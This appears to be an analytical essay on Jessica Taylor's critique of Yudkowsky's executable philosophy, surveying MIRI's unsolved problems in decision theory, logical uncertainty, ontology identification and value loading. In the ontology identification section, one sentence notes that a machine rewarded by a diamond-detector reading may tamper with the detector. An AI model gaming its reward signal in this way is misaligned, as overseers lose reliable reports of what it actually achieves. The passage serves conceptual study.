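# Jessica Taylor's critique of executable philosophy as a failed totalizing meta-worldview

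## The essay, its argument and its main terms

Jessica Taylor's short essay "Executable philosophy as a failed totalizing meta-worldview", published on 4 September 2024, argues that Eliezer Yudkowsky's project of executable philosophy failed as a general framework for thought and action. Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and rationality, uses the term for philosophy whose concepts could go into a computer program and whose answers arrive within years or decades. The essay expands a post on X and appeared on Taylor's blog, Unstable Ontology, and on LessWrong, the discussion forum Yudkowsky founded.

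Taylor studied computer science at Stanford and was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that Yudkowsky co-founded and that for years aimed at "friendly AI", a machine of superhuman ability whose goals are good for people. Until June 2024 it had a team working on agent foundations, which is mathematical research on what it means for a system that is part of its world to reason, decide and have goals. Taylor worked on these problems, so in the essay she is partly judging her own past work. In a later discussion she said she left partly because she disliked MIRI's security policies and partly because she expected advanced AI to take longer.

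### Philosophy that compiles

Yudkowsky gives two motivations for the idea in *Executable philosophy*, a 2016 page on the explanatory website Arbital. The first, from programming, is that the terms of a philosophical analysis should be useful to someone writing a program. The second comes from business, where people speak of executing a plan. Anyone who has to build a safe AI needs adequate answers within years or decades rather than centuries.

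To save time, he takes two claims as settled. The first is reductionism, which here means that the universe is a single, mathematically simple process with nothing non-natural added. The second is that human thought is computable. He argues that physics has better support than any philosophical argument against it, so the remaining question about a puzzling thing is how to reduce it. He still expects most reductive theories to be wrong.

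These premises let Yudkowsky replace philosophical questions with questions about how the brain produces them. For example, he asks what algorithm in the human brain makes free will and determinism seem to conflict, instead of asking whether the two are compatible, as philosophers do. The philosophers' question may have no answer, because "free will" may not mean anything coherent. If thought is computable, Yudkowsky's question must have one, because something in the brain does produce the puzzlement. He is not satisfied with an evolutionary story in which our ancestors felt free because the feeling was socially useful, since it gives a cause of the feeling without explaining the mechanism. The inquiry ends when the puzzlement is gone. Because people can stop feeling confused for bad reasons, he proposes checking whether one could now write the code for a machine that would be confused in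 the same way.

Yudkowsky treats ethics the same way, replacing the question "What is goodness made out of?" with "What algorithm would compute goodness?" Anyone who defines "good" in terms of "better" must then also explain how to compute "better". He gives the example of a philosopher who writes twenty pages analyzing a good chess move as one that is better than other moves. The analysis might all be true without bringing anyone closer to a program that plays chess. A programmer would say that the concept does not compile, meaning that no machine could run it. Yudkowsky calls the opposite mistake greedy reductionism. A programmer who has learned to compute control of the center of the board would make this mistake by claiming that a good move consists only of controlling the center.

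He thinks academic philosophy does badly by this standard. Philosophers earn publications by keeping disputes open, he says, so those who want a naturalistic ethics must keep defending naturalism instead of building on it. Many have also never learned to tell which of their concepts could be turned into working code. A reader who commented on Arbital's *Executable philosophy* thought this was unfair. The reader wrote that what goodness is made out of is not a very active topic in the profession, and that defining terms and weighing positions seems a sound practice. Some questions are also hard to turn into questions about designing an AI, such as "Are there unverifiable truths?" or when one thing is part of another.

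Yudkowsky's method could explain why people find such questions puzzling, but the questions would remain unanswered unless there was nothing more to them than the puzzlement. The reader's examples count against applying the method broadly, but they do little to challenge its use on minds and machines, which is the scope Yudkowsky's definition gives it.

### The formal ideas

The Arbital page contains no mathematics of belief or choice, so Taylor turns for it to the Sequences, Yudkowsky's blog essays on rationality, written mainly from 2006 to 2009. She identifies three bodies of theory in them, all older than the Sequences, and each makes some part of common sense precise.

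Bayesianism is the view that degrees of belief should obey the probability axioms and that people should update them by conditioning on evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* treats these as the two main elements of its formal apparatus. The axioms rule out certain combinations of belief: confidence in a proposition and confidence in its negation must sum to 1, to take the example in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probability theory and epistemology*. Conditioning governs change. Someone who gives a hypothesis H the probability P(H), and then learns evidence E, should move to

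P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's (VNM) utility theory concerns lotteries, which are options that yield various outcomes with known probabilities. Suppose a person can rank any two lotteries, ranks them without cycles, treats no outcome as infinitely better than another, and does not reverse a preference when the same third lottery is mixed into both options. Then each outcome can be given a number u such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected value, p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … Von Neumann and Morgenstern read the probabilities as objective chances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* notes that Ramsey, Savage and Jeffrey read them as degrees of belief, which connects the theory to Bayesianism.

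Neither theory settles what to believe before any evidence comes in. Solomonoff induction, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff invented in the 1960s, is an answer to that question. It treats everything an observer has ever perceived as one long string of data. It considers every program that could produce predictions about such a string, and gives each a starting weight that halves with every extra bit of the program's length. It then updates the weights on the data and combines the surviving programs' weighted predictions of what comes next. The dialogue in Arbital's *Solomonoff induction* applies this to the chance that Canada will invade the United States. In principle the theory fixes a number for that chance, given a choice of universal machine to run the programs on, though no one could calculate it. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, lists two well-known problems,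 that the prior depends on the choice of machine and that no computer can compute it. The first is less serious than it would otherwise be, because the predictions from different machines converge as data accumulate.

### From standards to a picture of the world

Taylor uses "worldview" to mean a set of beliefs about what the world is like. The Point's *Who Needs a World View*, a discussion of the philosopher Raymond Geuss, distinguishes this impersonal sense from one in which a worldview is an identity, as when someone is a communist rather than just a person who accepts Marxian economics. A meta-worldview is a set of standards for forming beliefs and making decisions, which someone then uses to argue for a worldview.

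In *What Do We Mean By “Rationality”?*, Yudkowsky (2009) defines epistemic rationality as systematically improving the accuracy of one's beliefs, and instrumental rationality as systematically achieving one's values. Probability theory is the standard for the first and decision theory for the second. People in experiments sometimes rate "Bill is an accountant who plays jazz" as more probable than "Bill plays jazz". This is a mistake, because P(A and B) can never be greater than P(A). Yudkowsky insists that the same laws apply to questions about where your bookcase is and how many hairs Julius Caesar had on his head.

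Yudkowsky's argument about quantum mechanics shows how he gets from standards to a worldview. In *The Dilemma*, from the Sequences, he compares two accounts of measurement. The collapse account adds a rule by which every outcome but one disappears. The many-worlds account drops the rule and keeps all the outcomes, in branches that observers cannot see. Both predict the same experimental results, so the odds between them depend only on their starting weights. Solomonoff's weighting favors shorter programs, so if the collapse rule added only ten bits, many-worlds would be favored by about a thousand to one. Yudkowsky says that traditional scientific practice would require a new prediction, which many-worlds does not make, and he asks the reader to side with Bayes instead.

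The blog Rationally Speaking (2010) published a complaint that the essay gives no argument for this opposition, and that many philosophers of science regard Bayesianism as a successful model of scientific practice. The complaint is partly right. The essay does argue for the opposition by comparing program lengths, but Yudkowsky does not show that working scientists ignore simplicity when theories make the same predictions. Taylor does not dispute Yudkowsky's conclusion. Three weeks before her essay on executable philosophy, she posted her own argument for many worlds, based on computational complexity. She also grants that the Sequences' standards are effective for how simple they are, and easy for analytically strong people to learn.

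### Totalizing and closure

Taylor calls this meta-worldview totalizing, which means that it is meant to apply to every domain and not to one subject matter. The word puzzled one commenter on LessWrong, who asked whether Newtonian mechanics would count, or Euclid's geometry. Another commenter answered that Newtonian mechanics would not: it describes how matter behaves, stays within that domain, and is not even a theory of how to do science. The same test excludes Euclid, whose theorems concern figures in space. (His method is another matter. Spinoza wrote an *Ethics* in the form of axioms and proofs, and a person who held that all knowledge should take that form would have something much closer to a totalizing meta-worldview.)

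It is less clear whether decision theory is totalizing. It holds that there is a best action for any observations and goals, so a commenter asked whether applying it to as much of life as possible would push someone toward a totalizing worldview. The reply distinguished the theory, which is fairly narrow, from its application, which can extend to practically any decision, and added that the Sequences contain more than decision theory. That seems right, since decision theory needs probabilities and utilities from another source before it can identify the best action. The Sequences come closer to a totalizing worldview because they also offer a source for the probabilities and a general account of what thinking is for.

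A framework can aim to be totalizing and still have gaps. It reaches closure when any real decision could be stated formally within it, whether or not the resulting computation is feasible. Arbital uses the history of computer chess to defend studying solutions that no real computer could run. In the 1830s Edgar Allan Poe argued that no automaton could play chess, because the position on the board doesn't determine the next move. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine with unlimited computing power could play perfectly by working through every sequence of moves. Chess was closed in this sense from then on, because the computation that would solve it was known, although it took another 47 years and several new ideas before the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion.

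Yudkowsky never claimed closure for the Sequences. In *What Do We Mean By “Rationality”?* he admits that nobody can carry out the full Bayesian calculation on most real problems, which concerns feasibility rather than closure. He also admits that some cases, such as those in which another agent predicts your decision before you make it, call the meaning of the mathematics into question, which is a gap in the framework itself. In *The Dilemma* he adds that in healthcare or economics one may be unable to lay out formally which hypothesis is simplest or what the evidence supports. Quantum mechanics made a good showcase because it is unusually easy to formalize.

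Taylor thinks closure would have been valuable even if it never led to friendly AI, because people could have used it to make real decisions by first formalizing them. A version that ordinary computers could run would have amounted to friendly AI.

### The argument

Put as premises, the essay's reasoning runs as follows.

1. The framework of the Sequences had gaps. It lacked, for instance, a way to describe a physically realistic choice as a set of lotteries, to handle uncertainty about mathematics, or to formalize human values.
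2. MIRI's strategy for filling the gaps was to recruit analytically strong people, especially mathematicians and computer scientists.
3. Those people made some progress but did not come close to filling them.
4. MIRI has eliminated the team that did this work, so the project has ended.
5. Therefore the framework has failed as a closed whole.

Taylor first sets aside the most obvious charge against Yudkowsky, that he set out to build friendly AI and did not. Building a machine that makes things okay forever was always unlikely, so we learn very little from the failure. A probability calculation with invented numbers supports her point. Suppose a sound framework would have given MIRI a 2 percent chance of building friendly AI, and an unsound one no chance at all. Someone who initially thought the framework was 50 percent likely to be unsound should raise that to only about 50.5 percent after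 learning of the failure.

By the same arithmetic, how strongly the unfinished mathematics counts against the framework depends on how likely MIRI was to finish it if the framework were sound. Taylor gives no estimate, but she reports that some people judged early on that a small technical team could not complete the philosophy. If they were right, MIRI's failure is weak evidence against the philosophy. The conclusion is safest if "failed" means only that people tried to close the framework and did not manage it, and that the main effort has stopped. It does not follow that Bayesianism is false or that no one could ever close the framework, and Taylor does not say so. She allows that the original ideas may have been mostly correct and MIRI's recruiting strategy at fault. She also allows that totalizing frameworks may fail in general, a possibility she associates with the writer David Chapman.

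### Method, framework and research program

One commenter thought the charge of failure missed Yudkowsky's point. The commenter read executable philosophy as the claim that people cannot build an AI with the right goals unless they learn to translate philosophy into ideas that compile and run. The commenter called this an empirical proposition rather than a worldview, and thought its truth was still undetermined. This is a good objection to the essay's title, because failing to meet a requirement does not show that the requirement isn't real. Someone who accepts Yudkowsky's claim could take MIRI's failure as a reason for alarm about AI rather than doubt about the method. The commenter still agreed with much of Taylor's case, but described it differently. The Sequences also offer the hope of becoming, fairly quickly, far more rational than even the smartest outsiders, chiefly through Bayes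 and Solomonoff, and the commenter thought this hope had largely failed.

A different commenter asked whether MIRI had ever set out to solve philosophy, since the method never had a fair trial if MIRI took up philosophical problems only where friendly AI required them. The reply was that MIRI's topics, including decision theory, are philosophical problems, and that it is hard to see how anyone would build friendly AI without solving a good deal of philosophy. Yudkowsky's writing supports both sides. He defines executable philosophy by its use in designing and aligning machine intelligence, but he also writes that most philosophical issues worth pursuing should become questions about AI design "even as a matter of philosophy qua philosophy". His ambition for the method was broader than the set of problems MIRI tried it on.

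Taylor's title uses one name for things that can fail separately. One is the method of restating philosophical questions until their terms could run as code. This method would fail if the restated questions kept leaving out what people had wanted to know, or if the answers took centuries. Yudkowsky had allowed "years or decades" for the answers, and that time had not run out in 2024. Some of the method's defenders do not rely on MIRI's record. A commenter on *Some of Eliezer's founder effects on the AI alignment/x-safety field* argued that academic philosophers had simply lacked the right tools, and that theoretical computer science now makes their problems tractable.

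The framework is the combination of Bayesianism, VNM utility theory and Solomonoff induction that the Sequences offer as a guide to everything. It remains unclosed as long as some real decision cannot be stated in its terms, whether or not anyone is working on the problem. The research program is what MIRI paid people to do, and an institute can end a program over money, strategy or time without learning whether the mathematics was possible. Premises 2 to 4 concern the program, but the conclusion concerns the framework, so the argument works only if the problems on MIRI's list are real gaps in the framework and not just one institute's choice of what to work on.

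## The four problems left unsolved

In her essay, Taylor names decision theory, logical uncertainty and value loading as unsolved problems. In the comments she adds ontology identification, which means finding the things a system's goal refers to within its model of the world.

### Decision theory

VNM theory takes its lotteries as given, but people rarely face explicit lotteries outside a casino. They face physical situations that they are part of, and they have to work out which outcomes each action would bring and with what probabilities. Taylor's problem of decision theory is how to make this translation. It is usually easy, but not in Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969.

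An agent stands in front of two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor, who has been right about such choices 99 percent of the time, filled box B only if she predicted that the agent would leave box A behind. She has already gone, and the agent can now take box B alone or take both.

One way to get the lotteries is to condition on the act, treating the choice as evidence about what the predictor did:

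one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

Another way is to hold the prediction fixed, since nothing the agent does now can change it. If p is the chance that box B is full, then:

one box: p × $1,000,000

two boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes is now better by $1,000, whatever p is. Evidential decision theory uses the first method and causal decision theory the second. Both maximize expected utility without violating a VNM axiom. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) point out that a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce covers both theories and leaves open how an agent should work out what would happen if it acted differently. The gap is therefore in the framework itself and does not result from MIRI's choice of what to work on.

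One can't simply settle on conditioning either. Suppose a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking, while smoking itself is harmless. A simple evidential agent gives up smoking because smoking would be evidence of the lesion, even though abstaining cannot remove it.

The problem gets harder when an agent can reason about its own code. An evidential agent that is certain it will take one box cannot calculate the value of taking two, because conditioning on an event of probability zero is undefined. It therefore takes one box merely because it was sure it would. A program that can read its own source might become certain in this way. A causal agent avoids the undefined calculation by imagining that its hand moves differently while its program stays the same, but a predictor who has studied the program bases the prediction on that program. The agent needs to know what would follow if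 its program had a different output. The output is a mathematical fact, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a false statement. A program that has proved it will take one box can therefore also prove that taking two would yield any payoff, whether a billion dollars or nothing.

Yudkowsky and Soares propose functional decision theory to handle this. The agent treats its choice as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would be best. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the world both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, and anyone who imagines a different sum should imagine both displays changing. The predictor's model of the agent is like the second calculator. When the agent imagines its function returning "two boxes", it imagines the predictor's model returning the same. It therefore expects $990,000 from taking one box and $11,000 from taking both, so it takes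 one. The same agent smokes in the lesion problem because the lesion does not compute anything.

Functional decision theory also does well where causal and evidential decision theory both fail. A driver who can detect lies with 99 percent accuracy finds an agent dying in the desert and offers a ride for $1,000, payable in town. Causal and evidential agents would keep the money once they were in town, so they cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves them. A functional agent would pay, so it gets the ride and survives. Defenders of causal decision theory reply that such cases reward irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that Newcomb's predictor gives the million to anyone who predictably takes one box, whatever their reasoning. The two sides disagree about whether winning in these cases is a sign of rationality, so comparing winnings can't settle the dispute.

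The problem with closure lies in how the theory is defined. Yudkowsky and Soares first write the theory using an operator called "true", which would take a false mathematical statement and return what the world would be like if it held. They say it is not clear how to define such an operator, so they require someone to supply a graph showing what depends on the function's output. For Newcomb's problem, they draw the graph themselves. How an agent could learn the graph from observation is "perhaps the largest open problem" in the theory. They call the difficulty technical rather than philosophical, because mathematicians reason comfortably about claims that may turn out to be contradictions. That is a reason to expect an answer, but drawing the graph already requires solving most of what makes Newcomb's problem hard.

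Later work did solve a related problem about games. A Bayesian player needs beliefs about the other players' strategies, and those depend on their beliefs about hers. If her prior gives no probability to the way they actually play, she may never learn to predict them. The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer posed the problem of finding a reasonably large class of strategies that also contains the best strategies for players who hold beliefs about that class. They called this the grain of truth problem. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, including Taylor, construct such a class that includes every computable strategy.

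The construction uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult it. A program could ask the oracle what it is about to do and then do the opposite, so no definite answer would be right. A probability of one half for each action is consistent, and the oracle uses consistent probabilities for all programs at once. The resulting strategies are limit-computable, meaning that an ordinary program can produce approximations that converge on them, though nobody can tell how close the latest one is. Closure does not require feasible computation, so this counts as progress toward it. But the players converge on an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which each player does about as well as possible with the others' strategies held fixed. A causal agent also holds the other party's behavior fixed when it decides to take both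 boxes in Newcomb's problem, so the theorem does not solve that problem.

### Logical uncertainty

An agent that has not yet worked out what its own program will do is uncertain about mathematics, and the probability axioms don't allow for that uncertainty. If A implies B, they require P(A) ≤ P(B). *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, then 1 + 1 = 2 implies it, so a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. The same applies to every theorem, however long its proof. The axioms describe a reasoner who has finished deducing everything, and they give no guidance on how confident a reasoner who hasn't finished should be.

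*Logical Induction*, which Taylor co-wrote and which her essay cites as an example of MIRI's progress, replaces the axioms with a weaker requirement. It treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices for shares in sentences. A share pays $1 if its sentence is true, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50 percent. A slow deductive process, such as a community of mathematicians, publishes theorems day by day, while traders buy and sell at the reasoner's prices. On any given day, each assignment of truth values that fits the theorems published so far gives a possible value for a trader's holdings. A trader exploits the reasoner if these possible values, taken over all days, are bounded below but not above. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader (one whose computing time on day n is at most polynomial in n) exploits it.

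Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. The trader can lose at most what it spends before the proof appears. After that, its gains grow by 50 cents a day without limit, so this reasoner fails the test. The test is a relaxed form of the Dutch book argument for the probability axioms, according to which a rational person's degrees of belief should never allow a set of bets that the person is certain to lose. A logical inductor has to withstand only bettors who can find their bets quickly.

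This means that every price must settle down, because if one swung forever between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could keep buying low and selling high. The limiting prices form a consistent probability distribution that assigns 1 to every theorem and 0 to every contradiction. The guarantee about speed is more useful. If a fast procedure generates a list of theorems with ever longer proofs, the inductor's price for the nth theorem on day n approaches $1, even when finding the proof would take far longer. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy checking enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims to start trusting the rest. When late digits of π are too hard to predict, the inductor assigns a probability of about 10 percent to one of them being a 7. It also learns what its own probabilities are, and it gives its future probabilities more weight than its present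 ones.

Garrabrant and colleagues avoid an apparent paradox in the last two guarantees by requiring each trader's orders to vary continuously with the price. Without this requirement, a trader could always win on a sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents, by buying below 50 cents and selling at or above it. Because orders must vary continuously, a trader that switches from buying to selling does nothing at some price in between.

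"Logical Induction" also gives an algorithm that meets its criterion, but calls it "ultimately impractical" because it wastes resources and has poor bounds on how long its guarantees take to apply. The expense alone would not leave the problem open, but the guarantees also concern the long run. An inductor whose first million days of prices were replaced with nonsense would still satisfy the criterion, so the criterion cannot determine the right probability for a particular digit today. Logical induction also doesn't supply what functional decision theory lacks, a definition of probability conditional on a false mathematical sentence. Once the inductor learns what the agent's function returns, it gives the other outputs a probability near zero. Yudkowsky and Soares, writing a year later, still had no such definition.

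A commenter on Taylor's essay doubted that the problem existed. The commenter assigned probabilities to mathematical statements while doing research, with no apparent harm, and asked why ordinary Bayesian probability was not enough. Someone replied that a Dutch book shows irrationality only if the bookmaker knows no more than the bettor. Suppose the bettor has measured two sides of a right triangle but has not calculated the third. A bookmaker who has done the calculation can take the bettor's money, and it is unclear whether this exposes a mistake in reasoning or just uses inside information. The replier suggested dropping the distinction and learning to avoid logical mistakes the way people learn to avoid empirical ones, by losing a limited amount and learning from the loss.

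The commenter answered that someone who could not finish the calculation could still put probabilities on the length, and that better-informed bookmakers are a risk in horse racing too. The replier agreed, having objected to the axioms, which a reasoner with limited computing power cannot enforce exactly, and not to using numbers for degrees of belief. Such a reasoner can avoid the Dutch books that are easy to compute but may fall for the hard ones. This seems to me the right distinction, and it supports Taylor's choice to ask for "something like Bayesianism" to handle mathematics.

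### Ontology identification

Suppose programmers want a machine to make as much diamond as possible. The machine's model of the world consists of atoms, so they define diamond as carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms, and set the machine's utility to the number of such atoms. Later the machine learns quantum physics and adopts a more accurate model in which atoms are not basic objects and may not appear at all. Its goal may now refer to things that its model does not contain. Conditioning on evidence cannot fix this, and neither can VNM theory, which assumes that the outcomes being ranked are already specified.

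*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011), an early paper from MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, named this situation an ontological crisis. An agent faces one when it replaces the model in which its goal was defined and the goal may have no clear meaning in the new model. De Blanc's example is an agent that must keep a region of space at a certain temperature, where its programmers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. Defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensory inputs would avoid the crisis, because those inputs stay the same when the model changes. But if the programmers want diamonds, a machine that pursues a reading on a diamond detector may do better by tampering with the detector.

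De Blanc's own method translates states of the new model into states of the old one. A map φ takes each new state to a probability distribution over old states, so applying the old utility function U after φ gives utilities to the new states. The method chooses φ and a map in the other direction so that each model reproduces the other's predictions as closely as possible. De Blanc tried this on an agent that wants to stand at the right end of a corridor it believes has four positions, then discovers that there are five. In the best of ten runs, the program matched the new right end to the old one and split the new middle position almost evenly between the two old middle ones. The agent still wanted to stand at the right end, as one would hope.

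The corridor is an easy case because the two models have nearly the same structure. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, and it works only for models with finitely many states and becomes intractable when they are large. Taylor's deeper objection is that physics does not match older pictures of the world piece by piece, so any translation must distort something. One can choose a measure of distortion and minimize it, as de Blanc does, but she thinks the choice of measure is more like a preference than something rationality settles. She had looked at the problem for some time and doubted that it had a satisfactory solution. A commenter fairly considered this very weak evidence that no solution exists, but her objection about the measure does not depend on how long anyone has searched.

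Two later theories approach the problem through the question of which concepts must survive a change of model. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) imagine two Bayesian agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about some observations but explain them with different hidden variables. Each agent's hidden variable accounts for everything the observations have in common, so the observations are independent once its value is known. Alice wants a guarantee that her variable can be calculated from Bob's, whatever Bob's turns out to be. Wentworth and Lorell prove that she has this guarantee if and only if each observation by itself determines her variable. The "only if" half holds because Bob could use either the first observation or the second as his hidden variable, so Alice's variable must be recoverable from each one alone.

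Wentworth and Lorell call a variable of this kind a natural latent, and their standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. Any large chunk of the gas is enough to determine the temperature, and once one knows it, the details of one chunk give no further information about another. This applies to de Blanc's thermostat. If a new physics makes the same predictions about the chunks and explains what they have in common, it contains enough information to recover the temperature, whether or not it mentions atoms. The guarantee survives small errors in the conditions, but it requires the two agents to agree on the predictions and on how to divide the observations. Natural latents also do not always exist, as Wentworth and Lorell note, and a concept such as friendship may not be one.

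Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation allows for many overlapping concepts at once. Demski (2025) explains it in *Condensation* with the example of an information desk whose clerks look up answers in notebooks. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps answer, and a clerk must fetch every notebook tagged with any question a visitor asks. The aim is to fetch as little text as possible. Fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations, so putting the equations in their own notebook is more efficient than copying them into the notebooks for both subjects. Eisenstat proved that any two people who organize the same information nearly as efficiently as possible will have approximately equivalent notebooks, so each can translate the other's concepts.

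This is a stronger result for ontology identification than a translation chosen by an arbitrary measure, because the concepts match as a consequence of being well organized. But the conditions are demanding: in the ideal case, a single relevant observation must be enough to determine each shared concept. The cleanest known examples are artificial ones involving biased dice. Neither theory yet translates a goal that someone cares about from one realistic model of the world to another. Gillen's *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* describes a new group whose projects include condensation.

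### Value loading

Value loading is the problem of giving a machine a formal goal that captures what people value. It inherits the diamond problem because people also value things such as friends, promises and freedom of choice, which belong to a particular picture of the world and may not correspond to anything in a machine's model. The programmers in the diamond problem began with a definition, but anyone trying to load human values would first have to find what to define, in brains that evolved long before anyone knew physics. People also have ontological crises, as when someone learns physics, concludes that free will is an illusion, and no longer knows how to apply ideas about blame.

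Taylor took this further in *The Obliqueness Thesis*, published on 19 September 2024, two weeks after the essay on executable philosophy. She criticizes the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom states as the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Yudkowsky's strong version adds that an intelligent agent can have a given goal with no difficulty beyond that of computing how to achieve it. Taylor rejects both the strong version and the opposite view, that all agents converge on the same goals as they become more intelligent. She thinks an agent can't be neatly divided into beliefs that improve with thought and values that thought doesn't change.

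Taylor argues that a change in beliefs can be offset by a change in utilities, leaving behavior the same. Suppose Ann thinks the chance of rain is 1/3, values having an umbrella in the rain at 6, and counts carrying it on a dry day as a loss of 2. Her expected gain is 1/3 × 6 = 2 and her expected loss is 2/3 × 2 = 4/3, so she takes the umbrella. Ben counts the same loss of 2 on a dry day, but he thinks the chance of rain is 1/2 and values the umbrella in the rain at only 3. His expected gain is 3/2 and his expected loss is 1, so he takes it too. The ratio of gain to loss is the same for both, so they would still make the same choice if the dry-day loss were multiplied by the same factor for each. An observer who saw only their choices could not tell whether they differed in their beliefs, their values or neither.

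The arithmetic is sound, but it only limits what one can learn from behavior. A programmer who stored an agent's probabilities and utilities in separate files would know which was which. Taylor considers this argument weaker than one based on limited computing power. VNM utility maximization is intractable in a complex world, so an agent of modest ability cannot have fully consistent preferences. As it becomes more capable, it will tend to change its preferences to remove the inconsistencies, because others can exploit them.

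Logical induction gives Taylor a worked model in which beliefs and goals are not cleanly divided. The inductor's probabilities for statements that no proof can settle may end up at many different values, much as goals may differ between agents. They also become more consistent with one another as the inductor computes, much as beliefs do. If symbols for utility are added to the inductor's language, its estimates of utility will shift in the same way. Taylor admits that her arguments are not mathematically rigorous, and this one shows only that the best available model of limited reasoning lacks a clean division, which a better model might have. If she is right, however, people have no finished utility function for value loading to copy, which is a worse problem than not knowing how to write one down.

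A commenter replied that Yudkowsky had recognized such complications early on with coherent extrapolated volition, the idea that the machine should aim at what people would want if they knew more and thought longer. Taylor answered that this idea assumes people's concepts can easily be carried through every change in their picture of the world. She added that nobody has formalized it mathematically, and that anyone who did would still need a theory of logical uncertainty to handle their uncertainty about what the formula implied.

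## Whether the research program failed

All four problems are still open, but that alone doesn't make MIRI's work on them a failure, because many good research programs leave their problems open. Taylor calls the agenda "now unambiguously a failed project". One commenter agreed with Taylor about the program but thought it odd to reject the whole worldview because a single institute hadn't solved every problem in about ten years. Whether they are right about the program depends on its purpose, which people who worked at MIRI describe differently.

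### What MIRI was trying to do

Taylor worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021), she recalls that the task was to create one formal theory covering values, decisions, knowledge and self-improvement. (CFAR is the Center for Applied Rationality, a related nonprofit that ran workshops on reasoning.) MIRI hoped to use this theory to build friendly AI faster than everyone else combined could build human-level AI, which its leaders thought would probably take less than twenty years. Taylor found the research fun, at least for a time, and counts reflective oracles and logical induction among her best work. But nobody produced the integrated theory, so the program fell well short of the aim she describes.

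Nate Soares, who ran MIRI during Taylor's time there and afterwards, described a more modest aim. In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, Soares (2018) wrote that the purpose of the work was "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense by accident. He gave the example of infinity. At ten, he couldn't see how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, or what would happen if you subtracted infinity from both sides. The best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. By twenty he was no longer confused, despite being a much weaker mathematician than they were, because their successors had worked out coherent concepts that he could learn.

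By this standard logical induction was a success, even though machine learning researchers don't use it. Soares writes that a few years earlier MIRI couldn't have written down any theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical claims, even in principle, and now it could. But the standard is generous, since almost any good theorem leaves someone less confused, and Soares admits that the case for MIRI's progress rested mostly on abstract arguments, with little to demonstrate. His overall goal was stricter, because MIRI had to clear up enough of the confusion before AI became capable of causing a catastrophe. It could therefore fail just by running out of time.

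One commenter thought Taylor's essay implied that MIRI had set out to solve philosophy, and asked whether it ever had. Taylor replied that she hadn't meant to imply this, and that "solving philosophy" was a grander slogan than any she thought MIRI had used. But she said MIRI's researchers considered their problems better chosen than the usual philosophical ones.

The commenter is probably right about MIRI's motives. In the 2013 LessWrong discussion *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?*, someone replying on MIRI's behalf defines success as building a friendly AI. But MIRI did not finish the theory, whatever its reasons for working on it.

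### Doubts from 2013

Taylor credits Wei Dai and Michael Vassar with seeing early on that a small technical team could not complete the philosophy. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, had independently arrived at some of Yudkowsky's ideas about decision theory. In *Outside View(s) and MIRI’s FAI Endgame* (2013), he takes an outside view of MIRI's plan, predicting how it will go from the record of similar projects. He argues that philosophers have taken many steps in the right direction but have almost never solved an important problem so completely that they could agree on the last word. Any design for a friendly AI ("FAI" in his title) makes many philosophical assumptions, and some of them might govern the world forever. MIRI's team would have to be right about all of these and know that it was right.

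Someone objected that this record is misleading, because once people solve a philosophical problem they start calling it science. Wei Dai replied that the problems that left philosophy generally had proposed answers that people could easily verify, by checking a proof or running an experiment. He didn't think the problems of friendly AI were like that. The objector answered that nobody can tell in advance which problems will be easy.

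Logical induction fits Wei Dai's description fairly well. Anyone with the training can check the proof that its algorithm meets its criterion, but no proof can show that the criterion captures everything we want from reasoning about mathematics. As Wei Dai points out, the inventors of Bayesian decision theory and Solomonoff induction also missed problems that others later found.

Yudkowsky was more hopeful. He expected the answers to hard philosophical problems to fit on a page or less once the confusion was gone. He wasn't troubled that earlier philosophers had failed, because he thought they worked in a completely different way. Wei Dai replied that a short answer can still be hard to find. For example, the answer to whether P equals NP, a famous question in computer science, is just yes or no.

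Wei Dai's main worry was different from the one Taylor credits him with. He told Yudkowsky he was afraid that MIRI would solve the problems incorrectly and think it had succeeded, not that it would fail to solve them and waste its donors' money. That has not happened, since MIRI stopped without claiming to have a finished theory. Taylor's credit is still fair, because his argument implies that a small team was unlikely to complete the philosophy.

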